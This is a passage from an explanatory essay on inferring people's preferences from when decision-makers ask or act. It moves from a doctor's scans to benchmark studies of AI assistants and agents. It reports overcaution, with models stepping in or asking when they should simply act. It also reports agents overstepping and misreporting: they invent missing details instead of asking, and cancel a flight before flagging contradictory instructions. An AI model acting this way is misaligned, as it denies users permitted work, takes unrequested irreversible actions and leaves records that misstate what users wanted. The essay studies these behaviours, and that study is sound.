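The observer can work out how much information missing from the records would explain the doctor's choices. Suppose the records put a group of patients at a 3 percent risk of a clot, and the doctor scans 60 percent of them. If she knew only what is in the records, her choices would make sense only if she were indifferent and chose at random, which requires a missed clot to be about 33 times as bad as a scan. But she may have noticed a sign that puts the risk at 5 percent for the patients she scanned and zero for the others. The average risk is still 3 percent, as it must be if her beliefs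 are accurate, but her choices now make sense even if a missed clot is only 20 times as bad as a scan.

That would require a very informative sign, one that appears in every patient with a clot and in about 59 percent of the others. A much weaker sign would be enough if she minds a missed clot more. If she considers it 30 times as bad as a scan, she needs a risk of only 3.3 percent to order one. A sign that appears in 67 percent of patients with a clot and 60 percent of those without would give the patients she scanned a 3.3 percent risk and the rest a 2.5 percent risk. Other doctors can say whether a sign as strong as the first one is plausible.

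Some explanations of her choices are impossible no matter how much she saw. If she scans 80 percent of this group, Doval and colleagues' condition implies that her risk threshold for ordering a scan is at most 3.75 percent. She must therefore consider a missed clot at least 27 times as bad as a scan.

The scan results can further narrow the possible explanations. If the strong sign explains why she scanned 60 percent of the group, 5 percent of those scans should find a clot, compared with only 3.3 percent if the weak sign explains it. Over 1,000 scans, that is about 50 clots versus 33, a difference the observer could detect if the hospital kept the results.

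## Evidence from AI assistants that ask

Researchers can give an AI assistant the same request twice with one detail changed, which a hospital can't do with a patient's symptoms. This makes it easier to test whether the assistant asks when an optimal agent would. An observer needs to know whether it does before drawing conclusions from its questions, or from the lack of them.

### An assistant designed to weigh each question

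*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* presents REVOIR, a method that makes a language model estimate the value of a question before asking it. The model lists several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then writes some candidate questions, simulates how each possible user would answer, and estimates how good its own response would be afterwards. It asks its best question only if

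expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question and answer > value of acting now

The value of acting now includes the chance that the user will correct a mistake. In the earlier fare example, an assistant picked the wrong ticket 30 percent of the time if it booked at once and 20 percent of the time if it asked first. Suppose the wrong ticket costs the traveller $100. If the booking is final, a question saves her $10 on average. But if she always notices a wrong ticket and can exchange it with $5 worth of effort, the question saves her only 50 cents on average. An assistant that follows the rule may therefore book without asking even when an uncorrected mistake would be expensive.

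REVOIR adapts in this way. In one test, it answered ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. With a small model (Llama 3.1 8B) and a generous word limit, it asked 5.2 clarifying questions per conversation when its reply was final. When the user could correct it, it asked 2.4 and received 1.2 corrections. A rival method that kept asking until it was sure enough asked 3.9 questions when its reply was final and 9.9 when the user could correct it.

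The other task was a household simulation in which agents prepared meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. After seeing examples of some users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 59 percent of those users' preferences and 56 percent of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned by other researchers to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An assistant that always asked scored about six percentage points lower than REVOIR.

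These are good results for an assistant, but more than 40 percent of the preferences were still unmet, so the finished breakfast was a poor guide to what the user wanted. The questions also reveal little about how much the answers mattered. The researchers set the penalty for each question at 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference scores 1, so a question shows only that REVOIR estimated the answer would raise satisfaction by more than 0.05 percentage points.

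Language models also played the users. To check the simulated users in the question-answering task, the researchers asked nine people to read logged conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 conversations but accepted 10 of the 18 answers it had rejected. Several of those answers looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users would probably correct an assistant less often than simulated users do, which would make correction less useful to the assistant and leave the observer with less evidence.

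### When an assistant doesn't ask

Ordinary assistants don't make this calculation. The same study gave GPT-5.4-mini a standard prompt that lets a model reason and then decide whether to ask or answer. When the researchers raised its reasoning effort above the low setting, it asked for very little clarification, and its answers didn't consistently improve. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to consider whether they need to know more.

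The traveller's assistant might stop asking about refunds after switching to a higher reasoning setting, even though nothing about the traveller has changed. An observer who assumes that the assistant asks whenever the answer is worth having would then conclude that she now cares less about losing a fare, or that the assistant has become surer of what she wants.

How much an observer can learn from an assistant's silence depends on how often the assistant would have asked if more had been at stake. Suppose a mistake would be serious on half of the traveller's trips. A well-designed assistant asks on 90 percent of those trips and 10 percent of the others, so when it doesn't ask, the probability that a mistake would be serious falls from 50 to 10 percent. Another assistant asks on 10 percent of the serious trips and 5 percent of the others, so when it doesn't ask, the probability falls only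 to 49 percent. A question from the second assistant is better evidence than its silence, since it raises the probability to 67 percent, but this assistant rarely asks.

An assistant can also avoid asking by covering every interpretation. When the researchers asked Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite who played Santa, it listed actors from several versions of the film. This may suit the user, but the observer doesn't learn which film she meant unless she says so.

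### Questions that can't change the decision

An assistant can also ask too many questions. Li and colleagues propose that an assistant should act when one action is acceptable under every remaining possibility, and they built a benchmark to test whether models follow this rule. Each pair of tasks has the same kind of gap or constraint, but the assistant should act in one task and either ask or propose a change to the requirements in the other.

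One pair uses the apartment example, in which four residents have ranked four apartments and the group wants to avoid giving anyone an apartment they rank very low. If the assistant doesn't know whether one resident prefers apartment 3 or apartment 1, apartment 1 is the best choice for the group either way. If it doesn't know whether the same resident prefers apartment 1 or apartment 2, the answer determines which of the two is best, so the assistant should ask.

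Other pairs leave out the group's objective or change its constraints, and the benchmark also covers meetings, the allocation of objects and the matching of two groups. Computer programs worked out the correct decisions, so the scores don't depend on a language model's judgement. Three models produced these results on 4,320 tasks:

| Model | Both decisions in a pair correct | Stepped in when it should have acted | Acted when it should have stepped in |
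|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.6% | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 11.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 21.7% | 3.8% |

The error rates for Astra and Claude are calculated from the published counts. Each wrong decision on a task counts as an error of the kind named in that column. A fourth model, GPT-OSS-120B, got both decisions right in 70.4 percent of pairs.

An observer who sees an assistant ask a question wants to know whether the answer could have changed what the assistant did. On the tasks with a missing preference, Astra asked 97.8 percent of the time when the preference mattered and at most 6.8 percent of the time when it didn't. Half of the missing preferences in the benchmark matter, so at least 93 percent of Astra's questions about preferences were useful. If only one missing preference in ten mattered, as might easily be true of everyday requests, the same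 error rates would lower that share to about 61 percent. For the other 39 percent, an observer would wrongly conclude that the assistant's decision depended on the answer.

The wording of the prompt also affects these decisions. Li and colleagues gave Astra another set of pairs, matched more closely on superficial features, and repeated the test with detailed instructions on how to format the response. The instructions were the same for both tasks in a pair and added no facts about the problem. For missing preferences, the share of pairs in which Astra got both decisions right rose from 44 to 98 percent. Two companies with identical users and the same model could therefore see the model ask very different patterns of questions, just because they want the output in different formats.

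### Agents that go ahead anyway

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds the opposite tendency in agents that use tools. It tests 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair but stop on the other, which differs only in a single detail, such as missing information, contradictory instructions or a broken tool.

On average, the models carried out 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have, but held back on only 59.1 percent of those they shouldn't have attempted. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs. Liu and colleagues count refusing and asking a clarifying question as equally good ways of holding back, so the models can't have asked more often than these figures indicate and may have asked much less. In the two categories where a question would help most, the published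 scores average 51 percent of pairs for missing information and 39 percent for ambiguous instructions.

Earlier work that Liu and colleagues review supports the same conclusion. In tests on Noisy-ToolBench, a benchmark in which users leave out information that a tool needs, agents made up the missing details instead of asking. Invented details are particularly bad for inference because they look like preferences. If a traveller doesn't give a return date and her assistant books the 14th, the airline's records will look as if she wanted to fly home that day.

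The models also refused or asked at nearly the same rate when their actions would change something, such as by deleting a file (63 percent), as when they only had to produce a report (62 percent). Whether an action changes something is a rough measure of the stakes, since a wrong report can do more damage than a deleted file. But an agent that ignores the difference between reading and deleting probably isn't considering very carefully how much harm a mistake could do.

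An agent may also act even though it has noticed a problem. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74 percent of the failures came after a tool had shown the agent the problem. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. If an agent asks the user what to do only after acting, its question isn't evidence that it thought the answer was worth waiting for. The observer therefore needs to know the order of events as well as which questions the agent asked.

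These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, whose models stepped in too often. The two studies tested different models, but that explains only part of the conflict, because both included Gemini 3.1 Pro. It failed to step in on 5.5 percent of the tasks that required it in Li and colleagues' study, but failed to hold back on about 35 percent in the other. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues put all the facts in the prompt and listed asking among the options, while the agents in the other study had to notice the problem themselves during a longer job. An observer can't use how often a model asks in one setting to interpret its silence in another.

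### What usage records leave out

Developers have much larger records of real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked with users in late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it.

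Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A simpler explanation is that complex tasks contain more decisions, and so more chances to ask. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of asking at each decision, regardless of what is at stake, it will ask on about 3 percent of tasks with three decisions and nearly 10 percent of tasks with ten.

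The agent's reasons for stopping also matter to an observer inferring preferences. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35 percent of cases and to clarify a vague request in 13 percent. These questions are mostly about what the user wants. Another 33 percent of stops were for test results, diagnostic information or missing credentials, so the user's reply might be a password or an error message. In 11 percent of cases the agent wanted approval before acting. Claude itself assigned these labels, and Anthropic couldn't check the conversations by hand because of its privacy rules.

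Even a complete log of such sessions would omit most of what the observer needs: what the agent believed before it asked, how bad it thought a mistake would be, which questions it considered and rejected, and what it would have done after a different reply. A developer could partly recover the last of these by replaying the conversation with the answer changed. If the agent does the same thing whatever the user replies, the question was useless for that decision.

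It is also hard to know which actions users approved. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, but by their 750th session, users do so in over 40 percent. An action that nobody looked at isn't evidence of what the user wants. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users, so they are probably still watching some of the time. They most often interrupt to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked, and both are better evidence of what they want than a lack of objection.

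### Measuring a model's beliefs and costs

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* has an agent record, as it works, both its confidence in its next action and its uncertainty about what the user is requesting. The agent asks for clarification whenever its uncertainty about the request reaches a fixed threshold. In tests where half of the requests lacked important details, agents using this method were better at identifying the incomplete ones.

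The two numbers help an observer tell whether an agent found the request unclear or the task difficult. But the threshold doesn't depend on how bad a mistake would be, so a question from this agent isn't evidence about the stakes. The paper also cites evidence that agents tend to be overconfident, so the recorded numbers may be too optimistic.

An observer can combine a model's stated beliefs with its decisions to work out how strongly it avoids different outcomes. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues do this for several models in four areas of medical diagnosis. They ask a model how likely the possible diagnoses are and what it would decide. They then fit the penalties for a missed diagnosis, a false alarm and a deferred decision that best explain the model's decisions.

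Deferring has the same role here as asking did in the traveller's example. If a model defers when the probability of disease is between 0.05 and 0.8, the range in which the traveller phoned, its choices imply that a missed diagnosis is 20 times as bad as deferring and a false alarm is 5 times as bad. The observer doesn't have to assume that the model's beliefs match the true risks, an assumption that caused a lot of trouble with doctors and travellers. Deferring is also a single option on the list, so the observer doesn't overcount it as it might overcount a question that can be phrased in many ways.

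But a model may not base its decision on the probability it states. Yamin and colleagues found that the fitted costs changed substantially when they put a probability in the prompt, even when it was the model's own earlier estimate. The models became more decisive, which implies a higher relative cost of deferring. In the example, the range in which the model defers might shrink to between 0.1 and 0.6. A missed diagnosis would then appear to be only 10 times as costly as deferring, and a false alarm 2.5 times, for the same patients. The model may not have fully used its own estimate the first time, or seeing a number may have made it less cautious. Either way, the fitted costs describe the model under a particular prompt.

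They also describe the model rather than its user, because the model made the decisions. Asking the model how bad it considers each outcome doesn't solve this, because many models described objectives that didn't match their decisions. Telling a model how bad to consider each outcome was also unreliable. If a user says that a missed diagnosis is 40 times as bad as deferring, and the model's ratio rises only from 20 to 30, an observer who takes 30 as the user's preference will have neither the user's ratio of 40 nor the model's original ratio of 20.

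Knowing how sure an assistant must be before it acts can still help an observer learn about the user from its actions. These actions add nothing when the whole conversation is on record, but often part of it is missing. Suppose an observer knows that an assistant books a nonrefundable fare only if it is at least 90 percent sure that the user wants one, and that it starts out 60 percent sure for every user. If it books a nonrefundable fare and the chat log is lost, the user almost certainly said something in favour of that fare. Without knowing those percentages, the observer couldn't rule out that the assistant books this fare for everybody.

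### Preferences formed during the conversation

Even an assistant that asks at the right moments may ask something the user can't answer. A traveller who has never thought about which way her hotel room faces may have no preference between the courtyard and the street until the assistant explains the difference. Her answer then depends partly on the explanation.

Sometimes the explanation only gives her a fact. If she has always wanted to sleep well and now learns that courtyard rooms are quieter, her underlying preference hasn't changed. The observer can treat the explanation as new information, as it would treat a client's reply about a meeting, and infer how much she values sleep. To predict her choice at another hotel, the observer also needs to know which rooms there are quiet and whether she knows it.

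The case is harder if she had no relevant preference before the conversation. Suppose an assistant tells a random half of its users that courtyard rooms are quiet and the other half that those rooms are dark. Seventy percent of the first group pick the courtyard, but only 40 percent of the second do. With enough users, the observer can identify both percentages, and therefore the effect of the explanation. But it can't discover what percentage of users "really" prefer the courtyard, because there is no such percentage. The overall average is 55 percent because the assistant gives each explanation half the time, and it would change if the assistant changed its script.

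The observer can still ask how many users would pick the courtyard whichever explanation they heard, since that preference doesn't depend on the script. The data only show that the share is between 10 and 40 percent. If the share is 40 percent, everyone who would pick the courtyard after hearing that it is dark would also pick it after hearing that it is quiet, and 30 percent of users would change their choice with the explanation. If the share is 10 percent, 90 percent of users would change their choice. Data from more users won't narrow the range, because each user hears only one explanation before choosing. Giving the same user the other explanation afterwards doesn't help either, because by then she has heard both.
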